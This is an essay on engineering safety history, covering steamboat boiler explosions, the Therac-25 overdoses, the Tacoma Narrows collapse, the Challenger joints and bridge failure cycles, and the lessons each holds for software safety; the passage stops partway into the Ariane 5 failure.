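Engineers relied mainly on two devices. A safety valve lifts to release steam when the pressure passes a set limit. A fusible plug is a stopper of lead or a soft alloy that melts when the boiler overheats. Each guards against one kind of failure. If rust has thinned the seam of the boiler above to 0.08 inches, the seam splits at 107 psi, before a valve set at 110 psi would open.

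Leveson gives two reasons why explosions kept increasing despite these devices. The boilers' designers didn't understand what went on inside them, and they assumed operators would be careful and capable. The actual operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by disabling its safety valve. Bernhardt is more sympathetic to the operators. A boat that lost power in a fast current could hit the bank or another boat, so a sudden burst of steam was sometimes the safest choice. Boat engineers who relied on these bursts disabled anything that limited the pressure.

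The most ambitious plug also failed. Cadwallader Evans, Oliver's son, perfected a "safety guard" in 1850 that used an alloy to warn the engineer when the boiler grew too hot. The guard had scientific backing, and by 1855 hundreds of boats carried it on the orders of the US Treasury Department, which ran steamboat inspection. But government and academic chemists struggled to make an accurate alloy, and Bernhardt concludes that the guard apparently did not work well. Engineers called it "humbug", and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

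### What reduced the explosions

Leveson takes her casualty figures from the US Commissioner of Patents, who estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. Bernhardt found almost the same totals in a count by steamboat captain Thomas Haldeman and considers them slightly exaggerated. Bernhardt cites a 1993 recount by David Denault, one of Langlois's co-authors, that found 2,221 deaths in roughly the same period. Langlois and colleagues quote an older estimate of 3,270. The Commissioner's figure is therefore a reasonable but rough estimate.

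Governments were slow to act. In 1817 a committee of the British Parliament recommended frequent boiler inspections, but nobody carried this out. In 1824 the US House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, House members had almost no information about engines or boilers, and the resolution did not pass.

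In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate the causes. Its researchers worked from 1831 to 1836 and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that boilers exploded because the water inside broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen blew up. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, and that spraying water into very hot steam lowered the pressure instead of raising it. The research was good, but few people on the rivers read about it. The Institute printed 500 copies of its findings, which reached a wide audience only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

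Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required an inspection every six months but did not specify what inspectors should look for. Their only pay was a five-dollar fee from the boat's owner. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

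The act of 1852 was much stronger. It created a federal inspection service and required engineers to be licensed and boats to have a safety valve in a locked case. It set a maximum working pressure, which Langlois and colleagues give as 110 psi and Bernhardt as 150 psi. Bernhardt adds that boats usually ran at 175 to 200 psi and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold the boats to 170 psi.

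Once a year, inspectors also had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Cold water stores little energy, so a weak boiler leaks or splits without exploding. The test works even if nobody knows why the boiler is weak. In the example above, a test at 165 psi would split a seam thinner than about an eighth of an inch, whether the cause was rust or a dishonest boilermaker.

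Leveson relies on the historian John Burke, who presented the 1852 act as the remedy for a failed system. Langlois and colleagues tested this view by dividing explosions and deaths on the western rivers by the distance people travelled. The table shows the averages of their yearly rates.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 44 | 238 |
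| 1847–1851 | 9 | 105 |
| 1853–1857 | 2.4 | 19 |

Travel grew so fast that the number of disasters hid a steady fall in the explosion rate. The rate fell by about four fifths before the 1852 act, then by almost three quarters within a few years after it. Langlois and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors, to account for the long-term trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. They detected no effect from the 1838 law, but the 1852 act coincided with a drop of about 65 percent beyond what the other factors predicted.

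The act may not explain all of that drop. In the years just before it passed, boats were adopting clearer water gauges, stronger boiler ends and pumps that worked while the engine was stopped. The data cover only eight years after the act, and the paper is a first draft with at least one arithmetic slip, though correcting it doesn't change the conclusion. The drop does show up more clearly when it is dated to 1852 than to nearby years, which supports the case for the act. The paper suggests that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but it doesn't measure the effect of that research. There is better evidence that inspection helped, on top of many small improvements by boilermakers and crews.

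The 1852 act did not cover factories or locomotives, whose boilers kept exploding. Leveson reports that in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. Britain had about 39 million people and the United States about 84 million, so the rates were about 0.36 and 4.6 deaths per million, a thirteenfold difference. Deaths per boiler would be a fairer comparison, since a country with more boilers is likely to have more explosions.

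Leveson attributes the British record to high standards, finally enforced late in the nineteenth century. Private organizations did much of the inspecting. Manchester engineers founded an association of boiler users in 1854 to inspect members' boilers, and insurers soon offered the same service, since they had to pay when a boiler they had passed blew up. From 1882 the government also held inquiries into explosions. American insurers had also been inspecting boilers since the 1860s, so private inspection alone can't explain the gap between the British and American records.

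The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its engineering code for boilers in 1915, too late to affect the 1905 figures. According to Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, one rule bans boilers with lap seams, where one plate overlaps the next, from high-pressure service after 20 years. Cracks grow slowly in these seams, and inspectors can reliably find them only with X-rays or by cutting into the metal, so the rule sets an age limit instead of relying on inspection.

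### Leveson's parallels with software

Leveson argued that boiler technology lagged behind engine technology, much as software lagged behind computer hardware. Engineers had learned a great deal about steam in the cylinder but little about what happened in the boiler. She thought software researchers were inventing too many tools and testing too few of them. For example, some recommended formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification. She asked whether programmers who used such methods made fewer mistakes or produced safer programs, and said only experiments with people could answer this.

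Leveson's best example of a safety device that rests on a wrong assumption is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where duplicate parts keep a system running if one wears out. Redundancy works well if the parts fail independently, but separate teams of programmers can make the same mistake, and the majority answer is then wrong. This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. Leveson cites a series of experiments that cast doubt on whether the versions fail independently, although most computerised airliners of the time used the technique.

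Her other parallels are about people. Courts and newspapers blamed steam engineers for explosions and seldom criticised the designers, and she saw the same habit in computing. At a British chemical plant, a computer printed a long list of alarms after a power failure. The designers had assumed that the operator would shut the plant down at once, but he stood watching the list, wondering what to do. An airline with an excellent maintenance record gave its staff a program that made decisions for them, and the quality of their work fell because they stopped taking responsibility. Quality recovered when the airline changed the program to give only information, and only when staff asked for it.

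These parallels about people are stronger than the one about science. A boiler burst when the stress in its iron exceeded the metal's strength. Software has no such physical cause of failure, because it has no plates to rust and no stress to calculate. But its designers can still misjudge operators, and its owners can still gain by removing safeguards.

Leveson also concluded from this history that making a dangerous technology safer is a better strategy than opposing it. Watt campaigned against high-pressure steam, and Thomas Edison later campaigned against high-voltage electricity, but their campaigns only delayed these technologies. The electrical inventor Elihu Thomson also considered high voltage dangerous, but he developed safety devices for it and argued that they would give their makers a commercial advantage.

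The comparison is less even than Leveson makes it. Watt and Edison were selling the low-pressure and low-voltage alternatives, so their warnings also served their businesses. Trevithick accused Boulton and Watt of exaggerating his accidents in the newspapers. Leveson gives no accident figures to show that Thomson's devices worked, and in her own account of boilers, devices failed for decades until inspection reinforced them. She does report that British electrical engineers in the 1890s thought their strict rules had made electricity more expensive but safer than in the United States.

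Some of her dates are wrong. She says Watt repaired a model of an older steam engine at Glasgow University in 1786, the job that led to his improvements. He did this in the winter of 1763–64, patented his separate condenser in 1769 and was selling engines with Boulton by 1776. She also calls Edison an eighteenth-century inventor, though he was born in 1847. Neither error affects her argument, which depends on what happened after 1800. The correct dates give Watt's low-pressure engines a quarter of a century of commercial use before high-pressure engines arrived, which fits her view that rudimentary knowledge was enough for low-pressure engines but not for high-pressure ones. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has since used the steam engine to defend building things before their theory exists.

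### Two reactor shutdown systems

Leveson compares two early software systems for shutting down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Ontario Hydro's system for the Darlington power station in Canada had about 6,000 lines of code, written as simply as possible. Hardware timers guarded against some software errors, and the program was small enough for its makers to check by formal methods as well as by testing. The system planned for Sizewell B in England had about 100,000 lines of code and 300 to 400 microprocessors. Leveson wrote that it was too large for sophisticated verification. She also objected that it combined control and shutdown functions, so a fault that caused an emergency might also disable the protection against it.

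Her source for Sizewell was a newspaper article, and the contrast was less sharp than it suggests. Even the small Canadian program delayed Darlington's licence, and the regulator later made Ontario Hydro redesign the software to make it easier to maintain. At Sizewell, analysts did manage to check the software with a mathematical analysis tool, though with enormous effort. The designers also gave the reactor a second shutdown system that used hard-wired magnetic circuits and no software.

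Sizewell B began generating electricity in 1995, and no publicly known accident has been traced to its protection software in the three decades since. This record counts against the idea that so large a program was bound to cause a disaster, which Leveson did not claim. It is only weak evidence that the program is safe. Suppose the program has shut the reactor down 60 times without failing. By a common statistical rule, which divides 3 by the number of successes, we can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than once in 20 attempts. Showing in the same way that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take 30,000 successful shutdowns, and the second system matters because nobody can wait that long.

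### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson used it in her boiler paper as an example of engineers trusting software too much. The following year, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

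The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Combining the two was dangerous, as Leveson (1995) explains in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the machine fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out and absorbed much of their energy. The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable that rotated the right parts into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could hit the patient directly.

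An interlock is a device that physically prevents a dangerous action unless certain conditions are met. The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that stopped the beam if the setup was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the checks instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, with little documentation, and reused parts from older models. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. In it, AECL estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

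Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25 machines. The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. The patient felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician that he had burned her. He replied that this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the beam could come on without spreading, its engineers said it could not.

After the second overdose, at Hamilton, Ontario, in July, AECL blamed a fault in a microswitch that sensed the turntable's position. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault or find anything wrong with the switch, but they modified the design and claimed that this made the machine 100,000 times safer. In November the Canadian radiation authorities asked for more hardware interlocks. Four of the six overdoses came after that request.

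In December a patient at Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening on her hip after treatment on a machine with the modified switch. When the hospital wrote to AECL to ask about an overdose, the company replied that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, though it had known about the Hamilton accident for months.

The fourth accident, in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, began with a typing mistake. The operator entered "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons, and quickly pressed the return key through the remaining lines. The screen showed that the beam was ready. She started the treatment, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. The machine also reported that the patient had received far too little radiation. Operators often saw such interruptions, and a therapist at another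 clinic counted about 40 on some days. The Tyler operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again.

The first dose felt to the patient like an electric shock, and he was getting up from the table when the second hit his arm. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator didn't know he was hurt until he pounded on the door. His doctors had prescribed 180 rads for the session. He received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads, according to later simulations, in less than a second and on a spot about a centimetre across. The sensors reported an underdose because the beam had overwhelmed them. The patient lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died five months later.

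AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and couldn't reproduce the malfunction. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later it overdosed another patient, who died within weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will by making the correction fast enough.

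The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous tasks finishes first. When the operator reached the bottom of the screen, one task began setting the magnets for the beam she had chosen, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for changes, but a programming mistake made it stop checking after the first magnet. If she changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom within the eight seconds, this task kept the strong X-ray beam, while another task read the new letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. Leveson and Turner found that the tasks shared memory with no real means of synchronizing.

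As an immediate remedy, AECL told hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor up. In May the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and asked for a plan to correct it. AECL was still revising that plan on 17 January 1987, when a second patient at Yakima received a fatal overdose caused by a different fault.

This time the cause was a counter that overflowed. While the machine waited for the operator, the program ran its setup routine hundreds of times and added 1 to the counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter was stored in a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had left the turntable in a third position, used to aim a light at the patient, and happened to press the "set" button on one of those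 passes. The beam came on with neither the target nor the spreading magnets in place. AECL could fix the fault by setting the counter to a constant nonzero value instead of adding to it.

In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had the Therac-25 machines withdrawn from routine use. AECL revised its plan to fix them five times before the matter was settled that summer, and added hardware that would stop the beam regardless of what the software did.

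In her boiler paper, Leveson counts seven Therac-25 accidents and four deaths, citing her then-unpublished investigation with Turner. The published version of that investigation lists six accidents, with a date for each, and Leveson (2017) again gives six in *The Therac-25*. Six is the better figure, since neither later work identifies a seventh accident. Most accounts attribute three deaths to the overdoses, two at Tyler and the last at Yakima. The Hamilton patient died of her cancer in 1985, which may explain the fourth death in Leveson's earlier count.

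### Missing science or missing interlocks

If boilers exploded partly because nobody understood them, the Therac-25 is a poor comparison, because AECL did not need a new theory to avoid the machine's race condition or its byte overflow. Computer scientists had understood race conditions since the 1960s and had published methods for preventing them. Programmers also knew that a byte returns to zero after 255.

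The strongest evidence that the interlocks mattered comes from the Therac-20. Its software contained the same error that killed the patients at Tyler, but nobody noticed until after those accidents, because the interlocks prevented any harm. The error alone was not enough to cause an overdose. Removing the interlocks from the Therac-25 was roughly like tying down a boiler's safety valve, except that the designers did it instead of the operators. An interlock also resembles the water test of 1852, since it protects people from faults that nobody has found or understood.

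Better software would still have helped, and Leveson criticised AECL for poor testing and needless complexity. But the Therac-25's software had worked tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, and each repair left other faults in place. Leveson concluded that engineers should assume there will always be another bug and design machines so that no single bug can kill someone.

The Therac-25 is also unusual among computer-related accidents because it involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner point out that most such accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, which say what the program should do. A program with mistaken requirements can do exactly what its designers asked and still hurt someone, and a proof that it meets its specification would not help. In her 2017 article, Leveson complained that nearly all standards for safety-critical software still concentrated on whether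 the program met its requirements. She also found that engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, and that where they kept a hardware backup, software often controlled it.

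## Tacoma Narrows, Challenger and Ariane 5

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was one of the world's leading authorities on bridges, and he based his calculations on a respected theory that he had helped to develop. The collapse therefore weakens the argument, drawn from the exploding boilers, that software mainly needs more science. In *From Bridges and Rockets, Lessons for Software Systems* (1999), Michael Holloway, a research engineer at NASA, used the collapse and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to draw five lessons for people who build software.

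### What the deflection theory left out

The cables of a suspension bridge hold up the deck, and girders or trusses along the deck stiffen it. A heavy lorry pulls the cable down where it stands and lets it rise elsewhere, so the deck bends. Engineers at first calculated this bending as if the cable kept its original shape. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan worked out a theory that allowed for the change, and Moisseiff put it into practice. In this deflection theory, the bending moment left for the girder to resist at any point is

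M = M₀ − hy − (H + h)v

M₀ is the bending moment the traffic would cause at a given point if there were no cable. H is the horizontal pull in the cable from the bridge's own weight, and h is the extra pull from the traffic. The cable hangs a distance y below the tower tops at that point, and the deck sinks by v. The older method left out the last term, which depends on H and v. Because H is enormous in a long, heavy bridge, even a small v makes this term large, and the girder has to resist much less bending. A clothes line full of wet blankets likewise moves less than an empty one when somebody tugs on it.

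Designers who used the theory could therefore justify much shallower girders. In 1933 Moisseiff and his partner Fred Lienhard applied similar reasoning to a steady wind from the side. The deck swings slightly and the cables pull it back, so the deck can be narrower.

Washington's highways department had proposed stiffening the Tacoma bridge with trusses 25 feet deep, at a projected cost of $11 million. Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid plate girders 8 feet deep, and the finished bridge cost $6.4 million. If the steel along a girder's top and bottom edges stays the same, its stiffness grows roughly with the square of its depth. On that basis, Moisseiff's girders were about a tenth as stiff as the trusses would have been.

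Holloway writes that the engineers ignored the dynamic effects of the wind. Every term in the equation describes a bridge at rest under a steady load, so the equation leaves out how a moving deck changes the force of the wind on it. Holloway also writes that the engineers had considered sideways deflections and neglected vertical ones, which can't be quite right, since Melan's theory was about vertical deflection.

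### Condron's doubts

One engineer did object before construction. Theodore Condron advised the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the federal agency that was lending part of the money, and the loan needed his approval. He compared the proposed bridge with recent ones:

| Bridge | Width to span | Width (feet) | Span (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows | 1:72 | 39 | 2,800 |
| Golden Gate | 1:46.7 | 90 | 4,200 |
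| San Francisco Bay | 1:35 | 66 | 2,300 |
| George Washington | 1:33 | 106 | 3,500 |
| Ambassador | 1:31.1 | 59.5 | 1,850 |
| Whitestone | 1:31 | 74 | 2,300 |
| Delaware River | 1:19.7 | 89 | 1,750 |

Condron visited a professor at Berkeley who had tested models of suspension bridges and was "reasonably confident" that the sideways movement would not trouble anyone using the bridge. Condron also read the published discussion of Moisseiff and Lienhard's paper, in which one engineer wrote that their analysis should "silence all arguments for unnecessary floor widths". Condron yielded, citing Moisseiff's reputation. He still recommended considering a width of 52 feet, which would have made the width-to-span ratio 1:53.8, but nobody acted on the recommendation.

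The historian of engineering Henry Petroski thought the extra width might well have kept the movement within tolerable limits, but the Whitestone Bridge in New York gives some reason for doubt. It was more than twice as wide as Tacoma in proportion to its span, but it had shallow plate girders like Tacoma's, and it swayed in the wind until engineers stiffened it. Condron was right to be alarmed, but his table left out the depth of the girders.

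### How the wind brought the bridge down

The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge rose and fell so much that drivers sometimes lost sight of the cars ahead. Engineers added cables to restrain it. They also hired F. B. Farquharson of the University of Washington, who tested a model in a wind tunnel and suggested more cables, curved wind deflectors and holes in the girders. The bridge fell before anyone could carry out his suggestions.

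On the morning of 7 November, the clamps on one of the added cables slipped in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. A few minutes after ten, the deck stopped heaving up and down and began to twist about its centre line. Farquharson timed the twisting at 12 cycles a minute. At 11:02 a 600-foot section of roadway fell, and most of the rest of the centre span followed about six minutes later. The only casualty was a dog that refused to leave a stranded car.

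In 1991, engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan rejected the explanation many people learned at school, that resonance destroyed the bridge. Resonance occurs when regular pushes match the natural rhythm of a structure, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing. It should peak at one wind speed and weaken above it, but the twisting kept growing as the wind rose. Billah and Scanlan also estimated that whirls of air broke away from the girders about once a second, too often to match the deck, which twisted once every five seconds. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) traces the resonance explanation to a *New York Times* article published two days after the accident. A popular physics textbook and a classroom film later spread it.

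The better explanation is torsional flutter, in which the twisting deck changes the airflow so that the wind pushes it further in the direction it is already moving. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce Billah and Scanlan's account to one equation:

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

θ is the angle of twist, θ′ is the speed of twisting, θ″ is its acceleration, and ω sets the natural rhythm. The damping b measures how quickly the bridge's own friction would calm the motion. The wind's contribution a works against the damping and grows with the wind speed. While a is smaller than b, each twist is smaller than the one before. Once a is larger, the twists grow in proportion to e raised to the power (a − b)t/2, where t is the time in seconds.

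If a exceeds b by 0.02 per second, each five-second twist is about 5 percent larger than the last, and a one-degree twist grows to 32 degrees in under six minutes. On a real bridge other forces slow the growth, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted for about an hour before it collapsed.

Whether the cause was resonance or flutter affects what we should learn from the accident. If it was resonance, the wind happened to match the bridge's rhythm, and a bridge with a slightly different rhythm might have survived. Flutter begins above a critical wind speed, which designers could not find by calculating the bridge's strength. The official investigators reported in 1941 that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that engineers usually considered. Its factor of safety against a steady wind was adequate, but nobody had calculated how far b exceeded a.

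### Unknown and neglected failure modes

In *A Computer Science Perspective of Bridge Design* (1985), the computer scientists Spector and Gifford interviewed Gerard Fox, who had designed bridges for 38 years. Fox said that failures usually happen when engineers extrapolate beyond their experience and models. He said the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had never thought about the failure mode that destroyed it, while the designers of the Quebec Bridge knew about theirs but did not understand it well enough.

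The Quebec Bridge was designed to cross the St Lawrence River with a main span of 1,800 feet, which would have been the longest in the world. It collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it. Its designers had underestimated its weight and misjudged how its huge compressed members could buckle. Leonhard Euler's eighteenth-century formula for buckling describes a simple, slender column, and engineers had little experience with built-up members on this scale. Petroski writes in American Scientist (2004) that the chief consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, never visited the site, and that the principal design engineer had no field experience with which to interpret the warning signs.

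A larger factor of safety can protect against errors in estimating loads and strengths. Suppose designers aim for a factor of 2, but the bridge turns out 25 percent heavier than they thought and its members 40 percent weaker. The true factor is 2 × 0.6/1.25, or 0.96, and the bridge falls. If they had aimed for 3, the true factor would be 1.44 and the bridge would stand. A larger factor is much less reliable against flutter, because steel added to resist a steady load may do little to increase damping or change how air flows around the deck.

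But Fox was too lenient with the designers at Tacoma. Farquharson later listed ten suspension bridges that wind had destroyed between 1818 and 1889. Fox himself mentioned one earlier failure, the Wheeling Bridge over the Ohio River, which fell in 1854. The University of Houston's *Forgetting Failure* quotes a newspaper report that described the deck "lunging like a ship in a storm" and twisting before it fell.

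The engineer John Roebling had studied bridges wrecked by wind before he designed the Niagara railway bridge of 1855 and the Brooklyn Bridge. To resist the wind, he used a heavy deck, stiff girders and trusses, and diagonal cables that limited movement. Petroski (2007) describes how later designers gradually abandoned these features. They dropped the diagonal cables early in the twentieth century. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with no stiffening truss, although its width made it heavy enough to stay steady. Designers then built narrow, light bridges with shallow girders in remote places with little traffic.

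The 1941 investigators wrote that engineers had not realised that forces known to have wrecked lighter and shorter bridges could affect one as large as Tacoma. This suggests that some engineers knew of the danger but thought their bridges were too large to be affected. Such neglect is easier to correct than complete ignorance, because engineers could have read about the earlier failures, whereas they can discover a new failure mode only through testing, analysis or an accident.

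Once engineers took aerodynamic effects seriously, they made wind-tunnel tests standard for new suspension bridges without waiting for a complete theory. Fox still relied on these tests 45 years later because he considered the mathematical models of wind very poor.

### The Challenger joints

Engineers at Tacoma had too little data to support the theory they trusted. The *Challenger* accident of 28 January 1986 shows what can happen when engineers trust data without an adequate theory. The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters consisted of segments joined end to end. At each joint, a tongue on one segment fitted into a groove on the next, and two rubber O-rings kept the hot gas in.

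The manufacturer, Thiokol, had borrowed the joint from the Titan III, which had a reputation as one of the most reliable rockets ever built. Adding a second O-ring to the Titan's one looked cautious, but it required a longer tongue, which bent more easily. The shuttle's boosters also burned at a higher pressure, NASA meant to reuse them, and their insulation had putty-filled gaps that the Titan's did not.

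Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joint tighter. In 1977 its engineers filled a segment with oil and pressurised it to about one and a half times the level they expected at ignition. The steel held, but the walls of the joint moved apart and pressed less tightly on the O-rings. A test firing in 1978 confirmed the effect.

NASA's engineers feared that the gap could stop the second ring from sealing if the first failed late in ignition. If they were right, the second ring was a poor backup, because the same movement endangered both rings. More tests and seven motor firings eventually satisfied engineers on both sides that the rings would seal. Holloway reports that nobody had a good explanation of why the joint did not behave as designed.

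The night before the launch, several Thiokol engineers argued against flying because the weather was forecast to be far colder than at any earlier launch. The company first recommended waiting, then changed its position after a discussion with NASA and a private meeting. Hot gas escaped through a joint in the right booster, and the shuttle broke up about 73 seconds after lift-off. All seven crew members died.

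Holloway thinks the decision to launch Challenger was "not unreasonable" if both sides had an equal burden of proof. The worst O-ring damage had occurred on the coldest launch, but the next worst had occurred on one of the warmest, and cold test firings had caused no damage. This argument is too generous to the decision-makers because it leaves out most of the flights on which the rings had survived intact. The presidential commission compared the whole record and found damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

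Thiokol's own laboratory tests in 1985 had also shown that cold rubber springs back slowly. At 50°F, a squeezed ring still did not touch the metal again after ten minutes. The engineers who objected therefore had part of an explanation, but they could not prove that the joint would fail.

### Holloway's lessons for software

Holloway draws these lessons from the two accidents:

1. Don't rely heavily on theory without adequate data to confirm it.
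2. Don't go well beyond existing experience.
3. Study more than the recent past.
4. Where safety is at stake, give strong weight to the misgivings of competent engineers, even if they can't fully prove them.
5. Don't rely heavily on data without a theory that explains them.

The warning about going beyond experience is the hardest to apply. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the span of the Ambassador Bridge, which had opened two years earlier, and it still stands. Tacoma's span was well short of the record, but its designers went beyond experience in slenderness and lightness, which they did not think of as dangerous. Holloway recommends narrowing bridges in small steps, but this helps only if someone checks for new behaviour after each step. Engineers in the late 1930s had several swaying bridges to learn from and still did not think the bridges were in danger.

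Misgivings are also easier to respect in hindsight, because histories of disasters record the engineers whose warnings came true, and few people write about warnings that came to nothing. But Condron wanted thirteen more feet of roadway and the Thiokol engineers wanted a few days' delay, which were small requests compared with the loss of a bridge or seven deaths. Their cases support acting on an unproven doubt when doing so takes little money or time, but are weaker evidence for acting on doubts that would stop a whole project.

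Holloway applies the lessons to software in three ways. The soundest is his advice not to rely on testing alone or mathematical analysis alone, because each can expose mistakes that the other misses. A proof about a program rests on assumptions about the world, and a test covers only the conditions somebody thought to try.

He also tells programmers to stop embracing fads, because they should study more of their own history. His examples show how hard it is to recognise a fad. He listed artificial intelligence among past fads, and he predicted that enthusiasm for object-oriented design would "certainly" wane, but programmers still use it widely.

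Finally, he urges caution in putting software in control of safety-critical systems, though he admits that the accidents he discusses offer mixed evidence for this. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the *Challenger* commission, trusted the shuttle's software more than any other system he examined. Holloway also took some comfort from the nearly 70 safe flights since 1986. In 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*. Foam had fallen on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to accept it.

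### Do bridges fail every thirty years?

Paul Sibly and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, proposed in 1977 that this kind of overconfidence returns on a schedule. They noticed that major failures of metal bridges had come about 30 years apart:

| Bridge | Year | Years since the last | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | – | Engineers had stretched a design of trussed cast-iron beams to almost 100 feet |
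| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 | The designer had allowed for barely a fifth of the possible wind force |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 | Compressed members buckled |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | 33 | The deck fluttered |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | 30 | Steel box girders collapsed during construction |

Sibly and Walker thought that engineers forget why a design method works and where it stops working. After a run of successes, a designer "simply extended the design method once too often". They suggested that one generation of engineers may fail to pass its knowledge on to the next, but admitted that the 30-year interval between failures might be a coincidence.

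The Dee Bridge fits their explanation well. According to American Scientist, the government's inspector disliked the design and virtually admitted that he had passed it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The Tay Bridge is a poor fit, because none of its spans was longer than engineers were used to and the head of the inquiry called it "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". If the Tay is left out, the gap between the Dee and the next failure is 60 years.

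Fox lists other collapses, including Wheeling in 1854, a bridge at Niagara Falls in 1889 and the Silver Bridge in West Virginia in 1967. Sibly and Walker had a reason to be selective, since they wanted failures caused by extrapolation. But people can disagree about which failures qualify, and the more there are to choose from, the easier it is to find a pattern.

Counting forward from 1847 in 30-year steps gives 1877, 1907, 1937 and 1967, and every later failure in the table falls within three years of one of those dates. If notable bridges collapse at random, on average once every five years, the seven-year window around each date has about a 75 percent chance of containing a collapse. The chance that all four windows contain one is 0.75⁴, or about one in three. If notable collapses average only one a decade, that chance is about 6 percent. The list is therefore less remarkable than it looks,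 and the freedom to choose the starting year and the interval makes it less remarkable still.

A prediction would be better evidence. In 1993 Petroski forecast that the next failure would come around 2000 and involve a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables attached to the towers. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported this as a forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge would "fail catastrophically", but none did.

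In 2004 Petroski argued that two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, had fulfilled the prediction instead. Both swayed so much that officials closed them soon after they opened. The sideways movement made pedestrians fall into step to keep their balance, and their steps increased the movement. This was new behaviour in a familiar kind of structure, but neither bridge collapsed. The American Institute of Steel Construction later published a restatement (AISC, 2006) that named both footbridges and cable-stayed bridges as candidates for the failure predicted for 2000.

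After a motorway bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, Petroski told Discover that the collapse "might still be in the range". Investigators later found that some of the bridge's connecting plates were about half as thick as they should have been, which was an ordinary design mistake. The theory of a 30-year failure cycle is almost impossible to refute if a bridge still counts when it is of a different type, remains standing or falls seven years late. Brady (2013) was still asking in *The 30 year failure cycle* whether the pattern was a coincidence.

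Five cases are too few to establish a 30-year cycle, but they give better support to Sibly and Walker's explanation, which does not need a fixed interval. Engineers can forget a method's limits in much less than a generation if the people who set those limits move to other projects or don't document them.

### The loss of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds into the launch sequence of its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4.

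The software belonged to the inertial reference system, a set of sensors and a computer that measured the rocket's position and movement. One of its functions aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the ground crew could resume it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project partners kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

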